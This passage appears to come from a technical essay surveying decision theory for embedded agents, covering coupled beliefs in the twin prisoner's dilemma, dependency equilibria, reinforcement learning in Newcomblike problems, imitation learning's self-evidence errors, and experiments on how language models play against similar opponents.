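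Thompson sampling would also stop the agent from treating its actions as evidence about which universe it is in, because the agent would sample one universe and act as if it were certain of it. Action a does at least as well as b in each of the three universes, so an agent that sampled one of them and broke ties in favour of a would take a at every step, as a causal agent would.

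## What an agent's own actions tell it about similar agents

If an agent's world contains other agents like it, its own actions are evidence about what they will do. Meulemans and colleagues developed their theory mainly for this case. Their embedded Bayesian agents learn a joint model of actions and percepts, and choose actions using SAEDT or by planning k steps ahead. When such an agent considers an action, it gives more weight to universes in which it would take that action, and in some of those universes other agents take it too.

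### Coupled beliefs

Write π for the policy and ν for the environment that make up a universe. The environment may contain other agents. The agent's beliefs are decoupled if every universe has weight w(π) · w(ν), and coupled otherwise. Meulemans and colleagues measure the coupling of a universe by

S = log₂ [w(π, ν) / (w(π) · w(ν))]

and call it the degree of functional similarity. Its average over all universes is the mutual information between policy and environment, the number of bits that finding out one would reveal about the other on average.

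Two agents' policies may be coupled because the agents have a shared origin, like AI systems that start from the same base model or organisms that share genes. The policies may also be coupled because the agents arrived separately at similar solutions to the same task. In both cases, the policies have a common cause, which corresponds to the parasite in the toxoplasmosis problem.

Suppose the environment is a single opponent. The agent gives probability 0.1 to the opponent being a copy with the same policy, and 0.9 to the opponent's policy being drawn independently from the same distribution. For a policy with prior weight 0.001, the universe in which both players follow it has weight 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 0.001², about 101 times its weight if the two policies were independent. S is therefore about 6.7 bits. The upper limit on the agent's total prediction error falls by the same 6.7 bits in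 that universe and rises by about 0.15 bits in universes where the two policies differ. These are only limits, and some strongly coupled priors give exactly the same predictions as decoupled ones.

Meulemans and colleagues prove that a prior favouring short programs is coupled, whatever the programming language. If a policy and an environment each take 1,000 bits to describe but share nearly all their code, a program for the whole universe needs little more than 1,000 bits instead of 2,000, so its weight is far greater than the product of the separate weights. They also prove that, for any given bound, there are pairs of policies and environments for which S exceeds it.

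The theorem does not show how similar a particular agent should expect its opponent to be. S also measures any kind of dependence, including a belief that other agents tend to do the opposite. The theorem is compatible with Wyeth's result that joint and separate models give every history the same probability up to a constant factor, because the theorem concerns the weights of single universes, not the total probability of a history.

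### The prisoner's dilemma against a similar opponent

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players move at the same time. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

Suppose the opponent makes the same move as the agent with probability r, whichever move that is. The conditional values are

- cooperate: r × 3 + (1 − r) × 0 = 3r
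- defect: r × 1 + (1 − r) × 5 = 5 − 4r

Cooperation has the higher value when r exceeds 5/7, or about 0.714. This requires much stronger evidence than Newcomb's problem, where an accuracy of 0.5005 was enough, because the gain from defecting is larger here relative to what cooperation can bring. In the twin prisoner's dilemma the opponent is an exact copy, so r is 1 and the agent compares a payoff of 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting.

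A causal agent uses the same probability q that its opponent cooperates whether it is evaluating cooperation or defection. The expected payoff is then 3q for cooperating and 1 + 4q for defecting, so defecting is better by 1 + q for any value of q.

### Learning whether the opponent is a copy

An agent can learn r by playing repeatedly. Meulemans and colleagues analyse two agents that have the same prior, break ties the same way and see each other's moves. Each cares only about the present round, so neither cooperates to earn later rewards. The paper uses payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, but its method also works for the payoffs above.

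Suppose each agent starts with probability 0.1 that the other is a copy, and that in the early rounds an independent opponent is equally likely to make either move. A copy always matches the agent's move, while an independent opponent matches it half the time. If p is the current probability of a copy, the probability of a match is r = p + (1 − p)/2, and each match doubles the odds that the other agent is a copy.

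| Matching rounds so far | Probability of a copy | r | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 1.65 | 2.80 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.59 | 1.77 | 2.64 |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 1.96 | 2.38 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 2.21 | 2.06 |

The agents defect three times and then cooperate. After the fourth match, the probability that the opponent is a copy is 0.64. Once this probability is above 1/2, cooperating is better even if an independent opponent would be certain to cooperate, so the agents never defect again.

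An agent's own move is evidence about its policy, and therefore about the opponent's policy if the opponent is a copy. The move does not change the agent's estimate of whether the opponent is a copy, because the agent is equally likely to make that move either way. The agent can revise that estimate only after seeing the opponent's move.

If the agents start with a lower probability that the other is a copy, they may never cooperate. No number of mutual defections can rule out that the players are independent and both have policies that defect forever against a defector. Let m be the prior weight of such policies. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the agents eventually cooperate if the initial probability of a copy exceeds m/(2 + m), and otherwise always defect. (With the payoffs in the paper, the threshold is m/(1 + m).) If m is 0.05, the threshold is about 0.024, so agents that start at 0.02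 defect forever, even though they are identical. Meulemans and colleagues argue that a preference for simple hypotheses supports a high initial probability, since a description of two identical agents is roughly half as long as a description of two different agents of similar complexity.

### Equilibria for agents with coupled beliefs

In a Nash equilibrium, an agent that considers a different action holds the other agents' policies fixed. An agent with coupled beliefs doesn't. Meulemans and colleagues therefore define a subjective embedded equilibrium by two conditions:

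- each agent's policy is best in the environment converted from that agent's own joint model
- each agent's model gives the actual course of play its true probability

If an agent is certain to cooperate, its model has no conditional probability for what follows defection, so the definition supplies one as a limit. For example, a sequence of models can give probability 1 − ε to mutual cooperation and ε to mutual defection, with ε going to zero. In each model, the opponent is certain to defect given that the agent defects, so defection is worth 1 and cooperation is an equilibrium. If the models instead give probability ε to the agent defecting while the opponent cooperates, defection is worth 5 and the agent will not cooperate. Both sequences converge to certain mutual cooperation, so the agents cannot distinguish them from their observations.

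An embedded equilibrium replaces these private beliefs with shared knowledge of the actual policies and of a distribution over the universes that nature or a designer allows. Each agent uses the true probabilities for actions its policy may take and the shared distribution for all other actions. Every embedded equilibrium is also a subjective one, but some subjective equilibria lead to play that no embedded equilibrium produces. Every Nash equilibrium is an embedded equilibrium under a distribution that leaves the other policies unchanged.

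Meulemans and colleagues work out the single-round prisoner's dilemma only for perfect copies. Imperfect copies can be modelled with a shared distribution that allows all four pairs of moves and makes the two moves match with probability r. If both agents cooperate, each knows that cooperating brings 3 and values defection at 5 − 4r. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium when r is at least 1/2, well below the earlier threshold of 5/7, because the agents already know each other's policies. Mutual defection is an equilibrium when 3r is at most 1. For r between 1/3 and 1/2, no embedded equilibrium exists. An agent that randomises gives both moves positive probability, so it judges both by the opponent's true policy and prefers defection. An agent that cooperates against a defector also prefers defection.

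Wolfgang Spohn had already applied the idea of maximising conditional payoffs to games in 2003, when he introduced dependency equilibria to rationalise cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, as *Dependency equilibria* (2024) recounts. A dependency equilibrium is a joint distribution over all players' actions in which every action with positive probability gives its player the highest expected payoff, conditional on taking it. *Elliptic curves in game theory* (2025) explains that some cases again require a limit, because an action may have probability zero. It also proves that every Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium in games with two players who each have two actions.

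In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both dependency equilibria. So is the distribution in which each player cooperates half the time and the moves match with probability 5/7, because each move then has a conditional expected payoff of 15/7. Such mixed equilibria form a curve. *Totally mixed conditional independence equilibria of generic games* (2025) places Nash equilibria, where the players' moves are fully independent, at one end of a range and dependency equilibria at the other. A typical game has only isolated Nash equilibria but a high-dimensional set of dependency equilibria, so dependency equilibrium alone predicts little.

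Spohn's distribution can correlate the players' actual moves, whereas in an embedded equilibrium the players move independently given what they have seen, and the dependence matters only for actions they don't take. Meulemans and colleagues show that one can represent any dependency equilibrium as a correlated embedded equilibrium, in which a device first sends each player a recommended move. According to *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), Spohn traces the dependence to earlier causal interaction between the players, while in evidential cooperation it comes from similar ways of deciding in similar situations.

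### What the agents converge to

The main convergence theorem of Meulemans and colleagues covers infinitely repeated games in which every agent sees all moves and knows its own payoffs. The theorem assumes that each agent's joint model gives every history a positive probability and contains a grain of truth, and that each agent chooses an exact best response to its model. Then for every ε > 0 there is a time after which, with probability above 1 − ε, the agents' policies and models for the rest of the game form an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the agents' predictions differ from the true probabilities by at most ε. If all the agents also have the same model, their play comes within ε of play in some approximate embedded equilibrium.

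By assumption, the agents satisfy the best-response condition from the start. Over time they learn to predict accurately, which follows from the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins. A similar result holds when agents see only part of what happens, but the equilibrium is then correlated because their private histories are related.

Agents can converge without cooperating. The agents that start at 0.02 and defect forever also reach a subjective embedded equilibrium. Agents can also converge while holding false beliefs about actions they haven't tried. Suppose the agent in the table plays against a fixed program that defects three times and then cooperates unconditionally. The agent sees exactly what it would see against a copy, so it cooperates forever and gets 3 in each round. Based on its model, it values defection at no more than 2.44, although defection would bring 5. Coupled beliefs make this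 kind of error easier to make, because an agent may take its own departure from its usual policy as evidence that it lives in a bad universe.

Occasional accidents corrected such errors in the previous examples, but here they also end the cooperation between true twins. Suppose each player makes the move it did not intend with probability 0.01, independently of the other, and the models still have a grain of truth. As long as both intend to cooperate, an agent that defects by accident nearly always meets a cooperator. Its predictions converge, and since defection keeps a probability of at least 0.01, so does its estimate of what follows defection:

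- cooperate: 0.99 × 3 = 2.97
- defect: 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 1 = 4.96

Within any one universe, the players' moves are independent given the history, so an agent's move is evidence about its opponent's only while it can still change the agent's beliefs about which universe it is in. An agent that knows it makes a mistake one time in a hundred learns nothing from making one. Once their moves stop being evidence, both agents prefer to defect, and they intend to do so in every later round. Lasting cooperation in this model requires that the agents never defect or that they share the source of their randomness.

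An evidential decision theorist can reply that a slip is not a choice, and that a twin would still match a deliberate defection. To use this distinction, the agent would have to record its intended moves separately from its actual ones, as hardened AIXI does. Deliberate defection would then be untried again, so the agent's estimate of its consequences would depend on the prior.

### A dualistic agent that behaves identically

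Meulemans and colleagues acknowledge that because these agents plan by SAEDT, a dualistic agent certain of the converted environment makes the same choices. This raises the question of how embedded Bayesian agents are a new kind of agent.

Averaging the environments in a joint model of actions and percepts, while discarding the policies, loses the evidence that the agent's actions provide. Suppose an agent considers two universes equally likely. In one, action a and percept e each have probability 0.9, independently of each other, and in the other each has probability 0.1. In the joint model, a is evidence for the first universe, so e has probability 0.82 given a. If one averages the two environments without the policies, e has probability 0.5. A single environment can match the joint model's predictions only if it already includes the evidence from the agent's actions, so one has to build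 the joint model first.

Meulemans and colleagues also answer that the two agents have different beliefs. The dualistic agent is certain of its environment, while the embedded agent is uncertain which universe it lives in. This difference affects behaviour if the agent explores, for example by Thompson sampling, because the dualistic agent has nothing left to find out. They call the difference mainly philosophical for agents that only maximise expected reward.

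Meulemans and colleagues even construct a dualistic agent with a less contrived prior that learns to cooperate in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This agent has the hypothesis that the environment returns whatever move the agent makes, instead of the hypothesis that the opponent is a copy. If both hypotheses have the same initial probability, the calculations are identical. The dualistic agent cooperates because it believes that its move causes the opponent's, which is false when the players move simultaneously. Meulemans and colleagues consider a high probability harder to justify for this hypothesis than for the hypothesis that the agents are identical.

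That last point is doubtful for an agent that favours short programs, because a program that returns its input is about as short as a program can be, and AIXI's class already contains it. The two hypotheses make different predictions once the players receive different information. Under a shared policy, the players may then make different moves, while under the copying environment their moves still match. The case for embedded agents therefore rests mostly on their having more sensible priors and generalising better to new situations, since their decision rule is an existing one.

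### The causal objection

A causal decision theorist can accept all these probabilities and still defect, because defecting brings more whatever the opponent does. The philosopher David Lewis argued in 1979 that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem, and the causal reply about better options applies here too. An agent whose twin cooperates gets 3 by cooperating or 5 by defecting, while an agent whose twin defects gets 0 by cooperating or 1 by defecting.

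Meulemans and colleagues reply that causal decision theory is right for an agent that is outside the system it models. An embedded agent's decision is a process within the universe, and nothing intervenes on it from outside. They conclude that treating the action as an intervention makes the agent ignore evidence, so it predicts less accurately and ends up in mutual defection.

The argument about accuracy works against an agent that never updates on its actions, which is how the causal alternative is described. It has less force against a causal agent that treats its past actions as evidence and expects its twin to decide as it does. Two such agents correctly predict that both will defect. They disagree with evidential agents about whether the probability of the twin's move should vary with the option being considered, and accurate forecasts of what actually happens cannot settle that disagreement.

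Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, also recommends cooperating with a copy. It tells an agent to choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. This requires the agent to work out what would have happened if a deterministic procedure had given a different output, which nobody has satisfactorily defined. Meulemans and colleagues avoid the problem by making the agent uncertain about its own policy. When the agent considers defecting, it gives more weight to universes in which its policy defects at this point, and in many of those its copy defects too. An agent that has cooperated for a thousand rounds has no observations from such universes, so its belief that the copy would match a defection still comes from its prior.

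## What agents trained by reward or by imitation learn to do

The agents discussed so far follow decision rules that someone wrote down in advance. Engineers usually build agents by rewarding a program for good results or by training it to continue recordings of someone else's behaviour. Such an agent's behaviour may still fit a decision theory, even though nobody programmed one into it.

### Rewards that depend on the policy

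Reinforcement learning usually assumes that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and the agent's action. Newcomb's predictor may break this assumption, because it can respond to how the agent tends to act. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) therefore lets the next state and the reward depend on the agent's policy too. The paper calls an environment continuous if a small change in the policy changes the environment's responses only slightly.

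In one of their examples, a self-driving car picks a careful or an aggressive style at random each day, and other drivers cannot tell which. Careful driving may then look clearly better, because it prevents accidents and takes little extra time. But if other drivers learn that cars of this type are always careful, they start cutting in front of them. The reward for driving carefully on any given day therefore depends on how often the car drives carefully.

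Bell and colleagues study learners that estimate the future reward from taking each action in each state. The learner updates an action's estimate when it takes that action, and it usually takes the action with the highest estimate. An ε-greedy learner takes some other action with a small probability ε. A softmax learner gives every action some probability, with more for higher estimates, and concentrates on the action with the highest estimate as the temperature parameter falls.

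### Ratifiable policies

Let q(a | π) be the true expected reward of action a when the agent's policy is π. A policy is ratifiable if every action to which it assigns positive probability has the highest q under that policy. Such a policy is a best response to the environment that results from following it. The idea comes from philosophers who hold that a decision is rational only if the act it selects looks best given that decision. Schwarz's condition on plans is similar.

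The central theorem is that if a learner's policy converges, its limit is ratifiable in every state that the learner visits infinitely often. The theorem has two conditions:

- the learner becomes greedy, so that the probability of taking an action with a clearly lower estimate goes to zero
- the estimates become accurate, so that if the policy converges to π, they converge to q(a | π)

The proof is that if the limit policy kept taking an action that was worse than another under that policy, the estimates would eventually reflect the difference, and a greedy learner would stop taking the worse action. Standard methods such as Q-learning and SARSA meet the second condition in continuous environments if they store a separate estimate for each action, use suitable learning rates and keep trying every action.

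If a learner stops experimenting, its limit policy only has to meet a weaker condition. The actions in the policy must still be equally good, but an untried action may be better. Any policy that always takes the same action in each state meets this condition, so the learner could settle on taking one box in Newcomb's problem.

Every continuous environment has a ratifiable policy, but a learner may never reach one. In the Death in Damascus problem, Death waits for the agent in Damascus or Aleppo, and picks each city with the same probability as the agent does. The agent gets 10 if it avoids Death and 0 if they meet. The city the agent favours is more dangerous, so the only ratifiable policy is to choose each with probability 1/2. This is also the best policy, with an average reward of 5.

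An ε-greedy learner cannot follow this policy because it favours one city at a time. It goes to that city until its estimate for that city drops below its estimate for the other, then switches, and later switches back. With ε = 0.1 it averages only 1.8.

Softmax learners can do better. Bell and colleagues simulated a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo still gives a reward of 5, and the learners reliably found the ratifiable policy if the temperature fell slowly enough. But in another problem, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each of three actions with equal probability, and a softmax learner's estimates move it away from that policy whenever it comes close. Bell and colleagues prove that the learner's policy almost surely never converges. They also simulated ε-greedy learners playing rock-paper-scissors, with a loss ten times as bad as a win is good, against an opponent that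 chose each move with the same probability as the learner. The learners cycled through the three moves in longer and longer phases. Bell and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that even the long-run frequencies of the moves never converge.

### Newcomb's problem round after round

Suppose that a learner plays Newcomb's problem repeatedly and takes one box with probability p. The predictor knows p but not how the random draw will turn out, and puts the million in the opaque box with probability p. The expected rewards are

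- one box: 1,000,000p
- both boxes: 1,000,000p + 1,000

Taking both boxes looks better by 1,000 whatever the probability p that the agent takes one box, so always taking both is the only ratifiable policy. But a policy's average reward is 999,000p + 1,000, which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

A learner might keep p fixed for a long block of rounds, compare the average payoffs of the two actions, and then shift towards the better one. At p = 0.9, taking one box averages 900,000 and taking both averages 901,000. At p = 0.1, the averages are 100,000 and 101,000. The learner therefore learns to take both boxes, and its income per round falls from about 900,000 at p = 0.9 to little more than 1,000.

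The learner has to compare one-boxing with two-boxing over rounds with the same policy. If it pooled 1,000 rounds at p = 0.9 with 1,000 at p = 0.1, one-boxing would average 820,000 and two-boxing 181,000. One-boxing would look far better because most of it took place when the box was usually full.

This can keep some learners one-boxing nearly all the time. One example is a learner that usually one-boxes, experiments very rarely, and scores each action by the average payoff it has received from it. An experiment with two-boxing brings 1,001,000. Once such experiments make two-boxing look better, the learner adopts it as its policy, the predictor empties the box, and the next round brings only 1,000. It then takes about a thousand more successful experiments to raise the average for two-boxing above the average for one-boxing again. As the theorem requires, the learner never settles on one-boxing,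 but it one-boxes in almost every round. This is consistent with Bell and colleagues' results on long-run frequencies.

Now suppose the predictor foresees the action itself, including the outcome of any random draw, with 99% accuracy. One-boxing brings 990,000 on average and two-boxing 11,000, whatever the policy is. This is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, and the same learner comes to take one box. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) reports that SARSA learners run on Newcomb's problem and the prisoner's dilemma learned the action with the highest expected utility.

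The learner therefore seems to follow causal decision theory with the first predictor and evidential decision theory with the second. The first predictor knows only the learner's policy, so each random departure from that policy works like a randomised trial, and the learner measures what two-boxing causes. The second predictor also foresees the departures, so the learner's records contain the correlation that an evidential agent would use. Random slips ended the cooperation between twins in the prisoner's dilemma because they too worked like randomised trials.

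Very little foresight is enough to change what the learner does. Suppose the predictor foresees the actual action in a fraction k of rounds and otherwise knows only the policy. One-boxing then has an advantage of 1,000,000k − 1,000, which is positive when k exceeds 0.001. Bell and colleagues think a predictor that knows only the policy is more realistic for artificial agents, because someone with an agent's source code could know its action probabilities without knowing which action it will draw.

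### Learners that value whole policies

A learner could instead estimate a value for each policy. In Newcomb's problem, it would find that always taking one box earns far more than always taking both, whichever of the two predictors it faces. Bell and colleagues cite earlier results that such learners converge to the policy with the highest evidential expected utility among those they consider. Learning these values is difficult because there are far more policies than actions. A neural network could learn to predict a policy's value from a description of it, but Bell and colleagues leave open how practical this is.

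An agent's choices also depend on how its reward is calculated. Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent that maximises a score from an overseer, and distinguishes the agent's decision theory from the one the overseer uses to calculate the score. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem the overseer sees which boxes the agent takes and scores the choice before anyone opens them. An evidential overseer gives a higher score for taking one box than for taking both. Even a causal agent then takes one box, because its choice causes the score.

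In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) define rational learning without reference to the rewards that untaken actions would have given. Their agent faces a series of decisions and estimates its reward each time. It has a set of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts a reward. The agent must not overestimate its rewards on average in the long run. If a hypothesis keeps predicting more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it, and may keep rejecting it only if the total reward from these tests falls further and further below the total predicted. One way to build such an agent is to hold an auction in which hypotheses bid their predicted rewards for control of each decision, and the winner pays its bid and receives the actual reward.

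These agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. A hypothesis that recommends taking one box and predicts the resulting payoff is always accurate, so the agent must eventually earn at least that much. The agent does not need to experiment at random, and a predictor that knows its program can predict its tests too. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that such agents generally act as evidential decision theory recommends. A theorem shows that two such agents can also learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, although each cares only about the present round. The theorem does not guarantee this and allows many other outcomes.

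### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, another approach that evaluates policies, is meant for agents whose hypotheses do not include the true environment. A hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions with no probabilities attached to its members. The agent finds each policy's lowest expected reward under any distribution in the set, then chooses the policy for which this value is highest. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent keeps a record of the reward they would have contributed. This is meant to keep its later choices consistent with its original plan.

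In May 2026, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, described the first working version of such an agent. In their Newcomb problem the transparent box holds 1 and the opaque box 10 or nothing. A predictor with accuracy α reads the policy and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + 1 − α. The policy is therefore worth

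10 · [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + (1 − p)

This rises with p if the accuracy α is above 0.55. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent took one box when α was above 0.55 and both boxes when it was below.

The agent took one box because it compared policies, and any agent that compared the policies' expected rewards would have done the same. Worst-case planning does not explain the result, because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, which left it with nothing to learn and no set of possibilities to be cautious about. They add that an evidential agent would also take one box but for the wrong reason, which this experiment cannot test.

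The other experiments do test caution, but their environments do not depend on the agent's policy. In one, two levers give a reward of 1 with probabilities that may change at every step. The first lever's probability lies between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second's between 0.4 and 0.8. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. A Bayesian agent may pull either, depending on its prior, though with a uniform prior it also pulls the second.

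In another experiment, one lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. In a risky world, the better lever also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The Bayesian agents start with a probability that the world is risky, whereas the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one. Regret is the expected reward lost compared with the best policy for the actual world.

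| Worlds | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior 99% risky | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% risky | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% risky | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% risky | Bayesian, prior 1% risky | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does better than a Bayesian agent with a badly wrong prior and as well as one whose prior is right. In mostly safe worlds, its caution gives it about a hundred times the Bayesian agent's regret. The program handles only problems with a single state, finitely many outcomes and few hypotheses. None of the experiments requires the agent to learn how an environment responds to its policy.

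### Imitating someone who knew more

An agent that learns by imitation may copy behaviour that depended on information it doesn't have. *Shaking the foundations* illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog, with the prize equally likely to be in either. A demonstrator who knows where the prize is always opens the box that holds it. Recordings of her show which box she opened and what was in it, but not what she knew.

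A model trained on these recordings learns that the demonstrator opens each box half the time and always finds the prize. To imitate her, the model picks a box at random. Suppose it picks box 1. Its probability that the prize is there depends on how it treats its own output:

- as evidence: (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5) = 1
- as an intervention: 0.5

The second answer is right because the model had no information about the boxes when it chose. If it treats its output as evidence, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in whichever box it picks, and it is wrong half the time.

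The two calculations use the weights P(s | a) and P(s), which also distinguish EDT from CDT in a single choice. But the example doesn't refute EDT, because the model wrongly applies to itself a description that is true of the demonstrator. An evidential agent with an accurate self-model would know that its own pick is unrelated to the prize, and would also arrive at 0.5. In the toxoplasmosis problem, by contrast, Everitt and colleagues assume that the correlation holds for the agent itself.

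Repeated choices make the mistake worse. *Shaking the foundations* describes five levers, one of which pays with probability 0.75 and the others with probability 0.25. The demonstrator knows the best lever and pulls it with probability 0.6, and each of the others with probability 0.1. An imitator starts with probability 0.2 for each lever being the best. Suppose it pulls lever 3 and gets nothing. If it treats the pull as evidence, as joint AIXI treats its own actions, its probability for lever 3 first rises to 0.6. The failure then lowers it to

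(0.6 × 0.25) / (0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.75) = 1/3

The imitator now has more confidence in lever 3 than before it pulled the lever and failed. If it treated the pull as an intervention, its probability for lever 3 would drop from 0.2 to 1/13, or about 0.08. SCDT would make the same mistake, because it also treats past actions as evidence.

Imitators that treated their own pulls as evidence got stuck on a bad lever in two of three sample runs of twenty rounds each. Those that treated their pulls as interventions ended on the best lever in all three of their runs. Six runs only illustrate the pattern, but the calculation explains it. Treating pulls as interventions amounts to Thompson sampling on the imitator's beliefs about which lever is best.

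### Correcting the false inference

*Shaking the foundations* proposes a way to train a model to treat its outputs as interventions. The model predicts the demonstrator's next action, then samples its own action, which is added to the history. The demonstrator, who knows the hidden fact, says what she would have done at that point, and training adjusts the model towards her answer. The model also learns to predict its observations. Over many games, its own choice of box 1 is followed by a frog as often as by a prize, so it learns that its choice is not evidence about the hidden fact.

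This requires a demonstrator who can respond to the model's own games. Recordings alone are not enough, however many there are. If the model picks box 2 where the recording has box 1, the rest of that recording no longer applies. Switching to a recording that begins with box 2 doesn't help, because in every such recording the prize is in box 2. *Shaking the foundations* leaves open the problem of learning from recordings alone, which requires assumptions about what the demonstrator might have known.

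An imitator can sometimes infer the hidden fact from the history. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) separates hidden factors that the expert could see from those she could not, and uses the history to infer the ones she could see. If the imitator's observations soon reveal the hidden fact, the false evidence from its own actions matters little.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* that repeatedly retraining a model on its own actions also removes these false inferences. Once the recordings include the model's own games, opening a box no longer implies finding the prize. But the retraining data must contain what really happened. *Shaking the foundations* warns that a language model retrained on its own text will only confirm its errors.

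Retraining also helps with a second problem that Douglas and colleagues describe, which resembles the sink-or-swim example. A player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds pay 1, starting with a heart pays 1 with probability 1/2, and anything else pays nothing. A model learns from players who choose at random, and then imitates the successful ones. Only a quarter of the players who start with a diamond succeed, compared with half of those who start with a heart, so the model starts with a diamond only 1/3 of the time. Yet after a first diamond it would always choose two more. It starts with a diamond too rarely because its first choice is based on how the random players continued rather than on how it would continue itself.

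If the model now trains repeatedly on its own successful games, each round doubles the odds that it starts with a diamond. The probability rises from 1/3 to 1/2, then to 2/3 and 4/5, and approaches one.

An imitator can have correct beliefs about the boxes and still not act sensibly. Suppose finding the prize is worth 1, finding the frog is worth −1, and looking inside first reduces the payoff by 0.1. Looking is then worth 0.9, while guessing is worth 0 on average. The demonstrator never looks because she already knows where the prize is. A model that copies her never looks either, even if it correctly gives each box probability 0.5, whereas an agent that used the same beliefs to plan would look.

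### What language models do

Language models learn from text by writers who knew things they did not state. Douglas and colleagues imagine a model that does not know who wrote a research paper, so it guesses "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model may then treat its guess as established and build on it. In a conversation, a model should treat the user's words, but not its own, as evidence.

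Experiments show that earlier outputs influence language models, though not always through this kind of inference. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as new words arrived. The researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with ones containing a chosen share of errors. They scored each new step separately, so earlier errors did not count against later steps. Accuracy at the hundredth turn still fell as the share of errors rose. This happened even to models with over 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect after a correct history.

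A wrong total is evidence that the writer makes mistakes, not that there is a hidden fact about the numbers, so a model that predicts likely text may go on to make more mistakes. This case is closer to that of the card player, which expected to play like the people in its training data, than to that of the imitator with the boxes.

Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before they answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Training by reward may shift a model's aim from continuing a text to succeeding at a task, and these models work out each turn afresh because they do not see their earlier reasoning. Deleting the history also helped the other models, but asking them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem. The task is artificial, and the results vary with its difficulty. *Context Injection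 and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) found that models could still maintain a counter that increased by one each time under conditions where they failed to keep a running total.

*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports behaviour much like that of the imitator with five levers. The 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 tended to repeat whichever action was most frequent in its history, even if its reward was low. A random policy generated the histories, so the frequencies carried no information about the rewards. The model may have treated them as evidence of what someone knew about the rewards, or it may have just copied a pattern. The 27-billion-parameter version did not do this, but it stuck to the best action it had already tried.

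A model that stops exploring early is not necessarily drawing false inferences from its own choices. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) trained language models on demonstrations from a standard algorithm that uses only the visible record of actions and rewards. The models had access to all the information the algorithm used and performed about as well as it did, but they also tended to stop exploring too soon.

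Some current training methods deliberately use a teacher with more information than the student. In on-policy self-distillation, the student model attempts a problem, and the teacher, a copy of the same model that is also given the solution, supplies the target for each next word. This resembles the remedy in *Shaking the foundations*, because the teacher responds to the student's own attempts. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the teacher reached a correct answer from 77% of the student's failed attempts, compared with 37% for the student. The student isn't given the solution, so it can at best match the teacher's average behaviour over the solutions that might apply.

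A student trained this way may also copy the teacher's confidence, like the imitator that never looks inside the boxes. According to *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a teacher that already knows the answer stops hesitating, and showing it only the final answer is the riskiest choice. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that the method can make a model express less uncertainty, and warns that the model may give wrong answers with unwarranted confidence.

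Other experiments test which decision theory a model's choices fit. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine language models play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0 to 100%. Six models always defected at 0%, became fully cooperative between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. For comparison, an evidential agent with the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 used earlier would switch to cooperating at 71% if it took the similarity score as the probability that the other player would make the same move. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, and in its written reasoning it often treated the other player's move as fixed, as a causal agent would. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80% and not at all at 100%, which fits neither theory.

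The written reasoning of the cooperating models mostly concerned their own payoff, and some calculated expected values from the similarity score. But each result is based on only ten samples, and some models cooperated without usable evidence. Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 and Qwen 3.5 cooperated even when told only that a score existed but was unavailable, and Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise. Kundu and colleagues cite an evaluation by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in which more capable models expressed attitudes more favourable to EDT. But a model that endorses EDT may not follow it when it plays.
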